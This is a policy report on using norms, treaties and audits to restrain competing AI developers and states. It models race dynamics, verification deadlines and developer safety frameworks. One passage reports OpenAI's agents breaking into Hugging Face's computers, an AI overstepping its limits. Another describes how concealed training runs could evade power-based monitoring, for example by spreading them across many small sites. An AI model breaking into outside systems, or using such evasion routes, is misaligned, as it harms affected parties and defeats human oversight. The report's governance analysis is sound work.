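# Norms, Treaties and Audits as Restraints on Competing AI Developers and States

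## The actors, and why each hesitates to hold back alone

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do this work, most of them in the United States and China, and both governments treat it as a matter of national power. The competition is multipolar, meaning that several actors hold comparable power and none can impose rules on the rest. Restraint therefore has to come from arrangements that competitors accept, or from someone with power over a few of them. The three kinds considered here are norms, treaties and audits.

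A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, enforced by reputation, reciprocity and pressure rather than by law. Developers follow norms partly because they expect the others to do the same. One that breaks a norm risks losing staff, customers and the goodwill of its rivals.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Each state agrees not to race if the others agree too, and then has to make the companies on its territory comply. Most proposals add verification, which is how the parties check on one another, so that a government can hold back without having to trust its rivals.

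An audit is an independent examination of a developer's models, practices or claims. Lawmakers often pair it with a disclosure duty, a legal obligation to publish information or report it to an authority. Both make it harder for a developer to drop a safeguard quietly, and both give regulators, customers and rivals information they can act on, though neither forbids anything.

### The actors in December 2026

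In this report, an actor is a company or state that develops frontier AI or controls what a developer needs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest public models, and Meta and Elon Musk's AI company compete with them. People at these companies say openly that they would like to slow down but cannot do it alone. More than 1,200 employees had signed a petition to that effect by late July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

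The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM) and MiniMax. They are some months behind and have far less computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

The US and Chinese governments are competitors themselves, and each has power over its own companies that no foreign rival has. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Washington can therefore restrain a leading lab at short notice, but it may not want to. President Trump has argued that more regulation could let China overtake the United States, and has said repeatedly that the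 nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Beijing accuses Washington of trying to build a monopoly.

Some states that do not build frontier models still have leverage over companies they do not govern, because they can withhold something a developer needs. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands is home to the only maker of the lithography machines that produce them. The European Union controls access to a large market and has attached conditions to that access through its AI Act of 2024.

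### Models that nobody can recall

Open weights complicate every form of restraint. A model has open weights when its developer releases the trained weights, the numbers that make up the model, "for anyone to download and run" (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). A company that serves a model from its own computers can add a filter, suspend a user or withdraw the model. Once the weights are released, there are copies on machines the developer doesn't know about, and their owners can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Any restraint on the model itself therefore has to take effect before release.

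How far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones depends on what one measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, using its own index of general capability, put the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking skills. Based on these estimates, a capability that a leading lab reaches in January and offers only through its own service will probably be free to download between April and August.

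One entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how Zhipu's GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to build working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Both governments would resist a norm against such releases. China is pursuing wide adoption of its cheap open models, and the US Treasury Secretary wants more American ones to counter them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. The report also gives the case for openness, citing farmers in East Africa who diagnose crop disease on a handset with no signal and a Swiss consortium that owns its national model outright. Such users value the fact that nobody can take the model away from them, which is also why a released model cannot be recalled.

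### Two versions of the race

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each hold back or race, and they value the outcomes as follows, with A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute a payoff table with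 the same structure to those who want their country to race, but reject this view of the situation, in part because they doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else.

What the table leaves out is the chance that racing ruins both sides. Economists at the US research organisation RAND put it in. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, both countries pay a shared cost, *c*, if either of them speeds up at the expense of safety. Subtract a cost of 3 from every cell above in which somebody races:

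| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Now A's best reply depends on B. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (3 rather than 2). If B races, A does better by racing (−2 rather than −3), because the danger is there anyway and A may as well have the prize. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by changing course alone.

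In this example the switch comes at *c* = 2, the amount a lone racer would otherwise gain. Abraham and colleagues write that gain as (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* is the value of getting there first, *B* is the value of coming second, and *x* is the chance that a careful country still beats one that speeds up. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at one quarter, the gain is again 2. A policymaker could reduce it by shrinking the prize for being first, sharing more with whoever comes second, or making corner-cutting less of an advantage.

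Even in a stag hunt, each side needs some trust in the other to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, then in these tables A does better by holding back only when *q* is above 1/(*c* − 1). When *c* is 3, A must think B more likely than not to hold back. When *c* is 2.5, *q* must be above two-thirds. Verification helps because it raises *q* without requiring either side to like or believe the other.

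### Which game is it?

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how bad and how likely the actors think a disaster would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from disaster, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. This threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10 percent or more. One reader reasonably objects that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may put a very high personal value on winning soon, which raises the threshold.

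Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the same conclusion from the hawks' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, racing to build it risks both war between great powers and loss of control, so a state that cares about survival should prefer a joint halt. They call this situation a trust dilemma.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed continuously, rather than choosing once, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. In one intermediate case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5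 percent of its expected profit, which is small but enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse to slow down alone. Faster safety research makes pacing stable over a wider range of risk, but no rate of safety progress in the model eliminates the racing outcome altogether.

A third possibility is that some actors do not want mutual restraint at all. In a game called *Deadlock*, both sides prefer racing together to holding back together. The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure before the risk of losing everything is counted, since two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1 each. It becomes a dilemma only when constant recklessness carries more than about a 13 percent chance of losing everything. An official who thinks the real danger is below a similar threshold will see no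 problem for a treaty to solve.

Statements are only weak evidence of whether an actor is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify the others, as Quartz (2026) reported. A player in a stag hunt would say this, but so would a player in a prisoner's dilemma who hoped the others would stop first. Acts that involve a sacrifice are better evidence, such as letting inspectors in before a rival does or giving up a lead that one could have kept. The decisive evidence would be how a developer behaved once its rivals had verifiably stopped, but no leading developer has yet been in that position.

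The evidence so far is mixed, even within one company. Anthropic asks for a coordinated brake but also argues that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The heads of the companies talk as if they were in a stag hunt. But the two governments would have to sign a treaty, and judging by their public language, they behave more like players in a prisoner's dilemma.

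### Unequal players, and more than two of them

The tables above treat A and B as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one state lead. They find a situation they call Subversion, in which the leader would rather pause but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Their formulas allow a rough calculation for a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. Between equals, a mutual pause becomes stable once disaster would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the leader instead has an 88 percent chance of winning when both race, Subversion occurs when that ratio is between about 1.4 and 3.6. A danger that would persuade two equals to stop together can therefore leave the weaker side racing, which is a problem when the Chinese developers are behind.

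Trust is harder to establish among more actors. Suppose the loss from a disaster is still 3, so an actor will hold back only if it thinks the chance that everyone else will too is more than 50 percent. Suppose also that a single racer is enough to spoil the arrangement. If each of the others is 90 percent likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that they all do is 53 percent with six others and 48 percent with seven. Adding the seventh therefore makes the actor unwilling to hold back, even though each of the others is as reliable as before. Retaliation is also harder to target, because a return to racing punishes those who complied along with the one who cheated.

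Two things make joint restraint easier. First, an arrangement needs to include only the actors close enough to the frontier to spoil it, and the gap in computing power keeps their number small. Second, a government that regulates its companies reduces several actors to one. But the arrangement then depends on domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election every four years may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest.

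### Preventing harm and answering it

Preventive measures are taken before any damage occurs. For example, a regulator can refuse a release, or a state can withhold the chips for a training run. Responses come after the damage and include punishment, liability (the developer pays those it injured) and repair, such as patching the software that an AI system broke into.

The two overlap, because an actor that foresees a penalty may be deterred from incurring it. Using the payoffs in the first table, suppose an authority catches a racing developer with probability *d* and fines it *F*. The expected payoff from racing is then 5 − *dF* if the other developer holds back and 1 − *dF* if it also races. Once *dF* exceeds 2, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does. The developers then don't need to trust each other, as long as they believe the authority will catch and fine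 violators at that rate. If it catches half of all violators, the fine must exceed 4. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 20, which a company may be unable to pay.

No such authority exists between states. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, states are instead deterred by the threat that everyone will resume racing after a breach. That threat weakens the longer a breach stays hidden, and it works only if the cheater can still be hurt. A state that expected its lead to protect it from retaliation would have little reason to fear the penalty, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to impose one.

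Accidents are a separate problem because liability can make a developer more careful but cannot deter an event the developer did not foresee. The developer has to fix the model afterward, which works best if it still controls the model. A company can correct its own service for all its users at once, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model remain unchanged.

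## How quickly a restraint must work

A restraint prevents harm only if somebody can step in before the damage becomes permanent. Response time runs from the start of a violation or dangerous event to the action that stops it. Time to harm runs from the same moment to damage that nobody can undo. Any norm, treaty or audit offered as prevention has to pass this test:

*time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < time to harm*

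Arms controllers have long used a similar standard. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes the definition of effective verification that former ambassador Paul Nitze gave the US Senate during hearings on the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Nitze said the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit.

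Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs and one state secretly starts a larger one. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Detect: inspectors notice unusual power use | 60 |
| Confirm: they visit and rule out an innocent explanation | 30 |
| Decide: the other governments agree on a response | 45 |
| Act: they carry it out | 15 |
| **Response time** | **150** |

Training takes 120 days, and the state needs another 60 to put the model to a use that others cannot reverse, so the time to harm is 180 days. The restraint takes effect 30 days before then, but it would be too late if the state delayed the inspectors' entry by five weeks.

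Confirming a violation, deciding on a response and acting take 90 of the 180 days before harm, which leaves 90 for detection. If detection takes 60 days on average, and an undetected run is equally likely to be found on any day, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−90/60), or 78 percent. A restraint that is fast enough on average would therefore still find more than one violation in five too late. If better training methods then cut the time to harm to 120 days, only 30 days remain for detection and the chance falls to 39 percent.

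Planners tend to think about detecting a violation and forget the time it takes to act on it. The INF Treaty gave the Soviet Union until November 1989 to eliminate its SS-23 missiles. In early 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some, because East Germany announced that it was scrapping its own. The president's noncompliance report first addressed the matter about a year later, in February 1991, as Hafemeister recounts. The delay mattered little because the Soviet bloc was already falling apart, but it would have been too long for a treaty that had to work within 180 days.

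### What delay does to cooperation

Delay also affects whether anyone cheats. Suppose the two sides play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section every month, with *T* = 5 for cheating alone, *R* = 3 for mutual restraint and *P* = 1 for mutual racing. Each side holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and races from then on. A payoff one month away is worth *d* times the same payoff today, where *d* is the monthly discount factor. A low *d* describes an actor that is impatient or doubts the game will last.

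If the victim needs *k* months to find out and respond, the cheater collects *T* for *k* months and *P* from then on. Averaged over time with discounting, that comes to

(1 − *d*ᵏ)*T* + *d*ᵏ*P*.

Steady restraint is worth *R*. Restraint is stable when *R* is at least as large as the cheater's average, which rearranges to

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right side is 0.5. The longest tolerable delay is 6 months at *d* = 0.9 and 22 months at *d* = 0.97. An actor with the lower *d* values a payoff a year away at 28 percent of one today, compared with 69 percent for an actor with the higher *d*, so the same inspectorate might restrain a patient government but not a start-up that is running out of money. If the payoff from cheating alone rises from 5 to 7, the patient actor's limit drops from 22 months to 13.

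Real inspectors find violations after varying delays. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and AI governance, derives the condition for a fixed chance of detection each period. With the payoffs above, the monthly chance must be at least (1 − *d*)/*d*, which is 11 percent at *d* = 0.9 and 3 percent at *d* = 0.97. An 11 percent chance means an average wait of nine months, whereas certain detection would have to come within six months to deter the same actor. Unpredictable inspection deters better because the cheater may lose the game in the first month, when the loss hurts most. The paper measures neither the discount factor nor the chance of detection for AI, so these percentages are not estimates.

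*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) cites a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that cooperation can survive delays in observation if players wait long enough before they respond. It also cites work on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players can switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, where cooperation rises as reactions get faster. In theory, then, cooperation can survive slow detection, but the delay makes it harder to sustain.

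### When cheating buys a decisive lead

All of this assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater. Suppose that 12 months of undetected cheating give the cheater too large a lead for anyone to punish it afterwards. It then collects 5 every month permanently, which is better than 3 a month at any discount factor. At *d* = 0.97 the formula allows a delay of 22 months, but an alarm in month 13 would be too late. The longest permitted delay is therefore the shorter of these two limits. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) finds the same effect in games of limited length, where players pass alarms along a network. As the delay approaches the length of the game, the time left for punishment shrinks towards zero, and the game may end before the alarm arrives.

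When breaking a restraint could bring permanent dominance, governments that care more about the long run are more tempted to break it. An extra 2 a month forever is worth 2/(1 − *d*) today, where *d* is the weight a government gives next month's payoff relative to this month's. That is 20 at *d* = 0.9 and about 67 at *d* = 0.97.

One remedy is to require a deposit in advance, which a party forfeits if it cheats. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proves that such a scheme cannot sustain cooperation unless the deposit is at least as large as the temptation to cheat in the final period. A decisive lead turns the present into a final period, so the deposit would have to be worth as much as dominance. Someone would also have to keep it from the state that had just become dominant. It is hard to imagine anything a government could hand over that would meet both conditions. Where a decisive lead is possible,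 the response therefore has to come before anyone gains it.

### A pause with a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how many months that leaves. In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop improving their most capable AI while safety research continues. Either can secretly attempt a breakout, a departure from the agreement to gain a lead.

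The follower normally advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. Once the leader halts, the gap narrows and less remains to copy, so the follower has to make the remaining progress mostly through its own research. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. For the model to reproduce the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, diffusion has to account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Both figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which a group of forecasters judged that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped.

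Chips keep arriving during the pause, so a breakout that starts later needs less time to catch the leader. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A breakout launched in month 24 starts from the same capability as one launched on the first day, but with four times the research capacity, and it catches the leader in 5.74 months instead of 12. An observer comparing the two countries' best AI models before the breakout would see no change. An inspectorate that promised to find any breach within a year would be fast enough for the leader at the start of the pause but too slow by month 12, when catching up takes 8.61 months.

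Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 from a breakout that goes unanswered, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, so the chance of catching a cheater within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheater caught in time falls back to the racing payoff of 1.0. Compliance is the better choice when

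3.2 e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing rather than racing, and monitoring costs it 27*m*, so it will refuse any *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window, 6.89 months. If the victim has less time than that, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

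| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from pausing drops below the racing payoff of 1.0 after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Each month the leader needs to restart after a finding makes the date about four months earlier, so a one-month delay moves it to month 14.8 and a two-month delay to month 10.9. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's own proposal for a US-Chinese agreement has a five-year pause.

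An agreement is stable in this model under three conditions. The victim must prefer racing to waiting once it learns of a breach, because otherwise its threat to race is empty. Some level of monitoring must deter both countries and cost each less than it gains. The follower's catch-up time must be at least the time needed to restart plus the critical window. Mutual racing remains stable even when all three conditions hold, so a pause is possible but not guaranteed.

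The cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout on the first day would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, because a breakout is no longer worth the risk, but it is poor protection against one that misjudges its chances. To hold the success rate of a breakout to 10 percent, the parties would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either would pay for.

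A restraint has less time to work when rivals are closer together. A follower still six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so at the standard monitoring cost no agreement can begin. Between two equals, whether cooperation starts and how long it lasts depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it never starts if six months' worth is enough.

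Some terms allow more time. When both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, a pause becomes safer and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Halving diffusion, for instance by better guarding the leader's algorithms, adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months.

### How far to trust the date

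The model assumes that a leader overtaken during the pause loses its position. In its calibration, however, a leader that observes the full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower, once ahead, has nobody to copy and works at 13 percent of the leader's pace. Gan acknowledges this and says that the game applies where a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The model does not address the military question of whether AI offers such a lead before the final milestone.

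The payoffs are invented, as Gan also says, and the result is very sensitive to them, so 18.9 months shouldn't be quoted as how long a treaty would last. The game assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both sides race and 10 percent if both pause. The simulation behind it gives 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause. With the simulation's figures, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than rejoin such a dangerous race, so its threat to resume racing isn't credible until safety research has made racing more survivable. Cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, cooperation ends in month 0.1.

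The diffusion share is also inferred. Under a simpler version of the same equations, a four-month lead implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent. The difference matters because a follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would close a six-month gap in six months, which is less than the critical window.

In the model, inspectors' findings are always true and public, and the accused state never disputes them, so confirming them takes no time. If confirming them took a year, as it did in the SS-23 case, the agreement would be ruled out on the first day.

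The assumption most worth challenging is that computing power keeps growing during the pause whatever the parties agree. Catch-up time shrinks because chips accumulate, so it would stay constant if the parties froze their stock of chips. The AI Futures Project worries about the same stockpile, which it calls "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolves, and has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power. If negotiators can get a cap on chips, they should probably prefer it to another round of inspections.

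### The nuclear inspectorate's timetable

Nuclear safeguards have included deadlines of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA says that detection time should roughly correspond to conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. Inspectors then plan their visits around fixed goals.

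| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume, pessimistically, that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They leave out transport and final assembly, so inspectors have a little more time. Even so, the detection goal for metal is about three times the conversion time. An inspector who arrives at the end of the month could discover that plutonium is missing three weeks after it was made into bomb parts. Others would still have to confirm the loss, decide on a response and act. For the most dangerous material, the best-known inspection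 system in the world does not meet the strict test, though it offers deterrence through a high risk of exposure.

Experts have never agreed on how much speed matters. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) described a wide range of views and noted that many member states cared more about assurance that nothing was missing than about deterring diversion through early detection. According to the think tank FDD (2017), the IAEA in practice gives more weight to inspectors accounting for all the material than to their doing so on time.

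Responding too quickly is also risky, because some alarms are false. The 2001 glossary gives the usual chance of a false alarm in the material accounts as 5 percent or less. At 5 percent, an inspectorate that made 100 such checks on honest states would expect five false alarms. A false alarm is tolerable if it leads to a second look, but dangerous if it leads a rival to restart its AI programme. Confirmation should therefore be the last step to be cut, even though it is the easiest for a cheater to delay.

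The larger difficulty in copying the timetable is that plutonium stays about as hard to work with from year to year, while the AI equivalent of conversion time falls as chips accumulate and methods improve. In the next edition of its glossary, the IAEA (2022) plans inspections state by state but keeps the conversion times from 2001. A detection goal for AI would need an expiry date or a schedule for tightening it.

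### Slow harms, fast harms and irreversible acts

Some violations take months and leave traces. Finke (2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*) notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the quickest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months. Finke bases the notice period for leaving a treaty on the shorter figure. If an outsider obtained enough chips and broke ground, a party that gave four months' notice could resume its own work before the outsider's site was ready. Ordinary diplomacy can cope with harms that develop this slowly, provided somebody sees the construction.

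Whether monitors detect a concealed training run depends heavily on whether the site is declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a detector that reads a data centre's power meter. It flagged 68 percent of the hardest concealed training runs within an hour and all of them within six, a tiny fraction of a run that lasts for weeks. Monitors have no meter to read at an undeclared site, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that they cannot fully rule out hidden facilities with the power of 10,000 or even 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cheater can also spread a run across small sites, but the run then takes longer and is harder to keep secret. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations, spread over sites of 16 chips each, would need about 130 hosts to finish within two years, and every host adds people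 who could reveal the run.

Other harms are over in hours. A model that breaks into outside computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, can do its damage before a committee can meet. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an attack takes six hours, a monitor raises the alarm after 20 minutes and an engineer confirms it within the next hour. The engineer can stop the attack in time only if she is allowed to cut the system off without waiting for a board meeting the next morning. For fast harms, the decision must therefore be made in advance, as a standing order or an automatic stop. Treaties and periodic audits cannot respond this quickly, but they can require developers to have such a stop and check that it works.

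Once a developer has done something irreversible, such as releasing a model's weights, it is too late to respond. The AI Futures Project says that AI risk in general must be assessed in advance, because evaluating afterwards does not work when a single failure is irreversible. In practice, this means a rule against releasing a model until someone has checked it. Such a rule works in time because the harm cannot begin until the review is finished, as long as the developer obeys and nobody steals the weights first.

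Where no such rule exists, or where a foreign developer ignores it, the time left to prepare is the gap between a leading laboratory reaching a dangerous capability and an open-weight model matching it. That gap is about three to seven months, by the estimates in the previous section. Software makers can use those months to patch their products, but only if the laboratory tells them what its model can do.

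## Norms among AI developers

AI developers began publicly promising restraint before any law required it. They can change or abandon these norms quickly because doing so doesn't require a legislature or a treaty conference.

### How a norm takes hold

The standard account of how norms spread is about states. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few governments. The norm then reaches a tipping point, which they put at about a third of all states, including those without which the norm would be pointless. After that, other governments join quickly, mostly to keep their standing. About 60 governments backed a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, for example, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. In the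 last stage, officials and professionals learn the norm as part of the job and stop questioning it.

Among AI developers, the process might start when one company publishes a promise to test its models for dangerous abilities. A few rivals then make similar promises because researchers prefer to work for a company that has made one, customers start to ask, or the first company offers to go further if they join. Journalists and outside researchers compare the promises with what the companies do, and a company that falls short loses some staff and business. Like the fines discussed earlier, those losses deter a developer only if they are large and likely enough, and nobody is responsible for ensuring that they are.

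The theory fits companies poorly. When a third of the world's governments adopt a norm, they can make the rest look backward, but a third of the leading AI developers may be only two companies. The norm also needs nearly every leading developer to comply, because a single company that keeps racing can spoil the result for everyone. Most companies also answer to shareholders, who may care little about a company's standing among other developers.

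Another difference is that the party promoting the norm is usually a competitor. Henri Dunant, who campaigned for the care of wounded soldiers, did not command an army. A laboratory that proposes a limit on AI capabilities may have chosen one that favors it, and its rivals will suspect this even when it is untrue.

Competitors also promote conflicting norms. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that companies including Nvidia and Amazon published a letter in favour of open weights on July 24, 2026, and that 235 companies signed it. The signatories argued that outsiders can examine open models and find their flaws, whereas a few closed models create single points of failure. OpenAI signed later. Anthropic did not, and published its own position three days afterwards. Anyone promoting a norm against releasing dangerous weights therefore faces organised support for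 openness.

### The safety framework

The main written norm is the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. A complete framework has four parts:

1. **A capability threshold.** For example, the model could give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon.
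2. **A test.** The developer checks whether a model has reached the threshold, or is close to it, at set points in training and before release.
3. **A required safeguard.** This might be tighter security around the weights, or filters that block certain requests.
4. **A promise to stop.** If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer does not release the model or, in stricter versions, does not continue training it.

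Anthropic applied these steps in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Its tests had not shown that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but they had not ruled it out either. Requiring safeguards until tests rule out the danger is the better design, because a developer that waits for proof of danger may not get it until an accident happens.

The weakness is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. Testers who don't try hard enough can underestimate a model, and a threshold described in words leaves room for argument. OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches "critical", the highest tier of its framework, it will pause development until it can build better controls. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed that line, Nolan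 (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the line was crossed, but it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. According to Axios, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI may have done roughly what its framework required, but outsiders could not tell whether the framework was the reason.

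### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Neither government could enforce these promises, but outsiders could check whether each company had published its framework by the deadline.

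By 2025, AI developers had copied the idea of a safety framework from one another much more readily than its demanding parts. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. They used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies had neither put a number on the risk they would tolerate nor specified a capability at which they would pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, 17 points more than the leader.

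Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about an older set of promises, made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company could have good security without disclosing it, so these scores may understate what companies actually do, but rivals can't reciprocate restraint if they can't see it.

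The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have such frameworks. Elsewhere, a company that signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework risks only embarrassment.

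### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can also revise its framework to avoid violating it. The revisions that matter most for competition let a developer relax a safeguard if a rival goes ahead without one.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others do.

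Meta reached a similar position without an explicit clause. Its February 2025 framework set the threshold at whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival has released a model that can do the same harm, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables it, so the threshold effectively rises without a change to the text.

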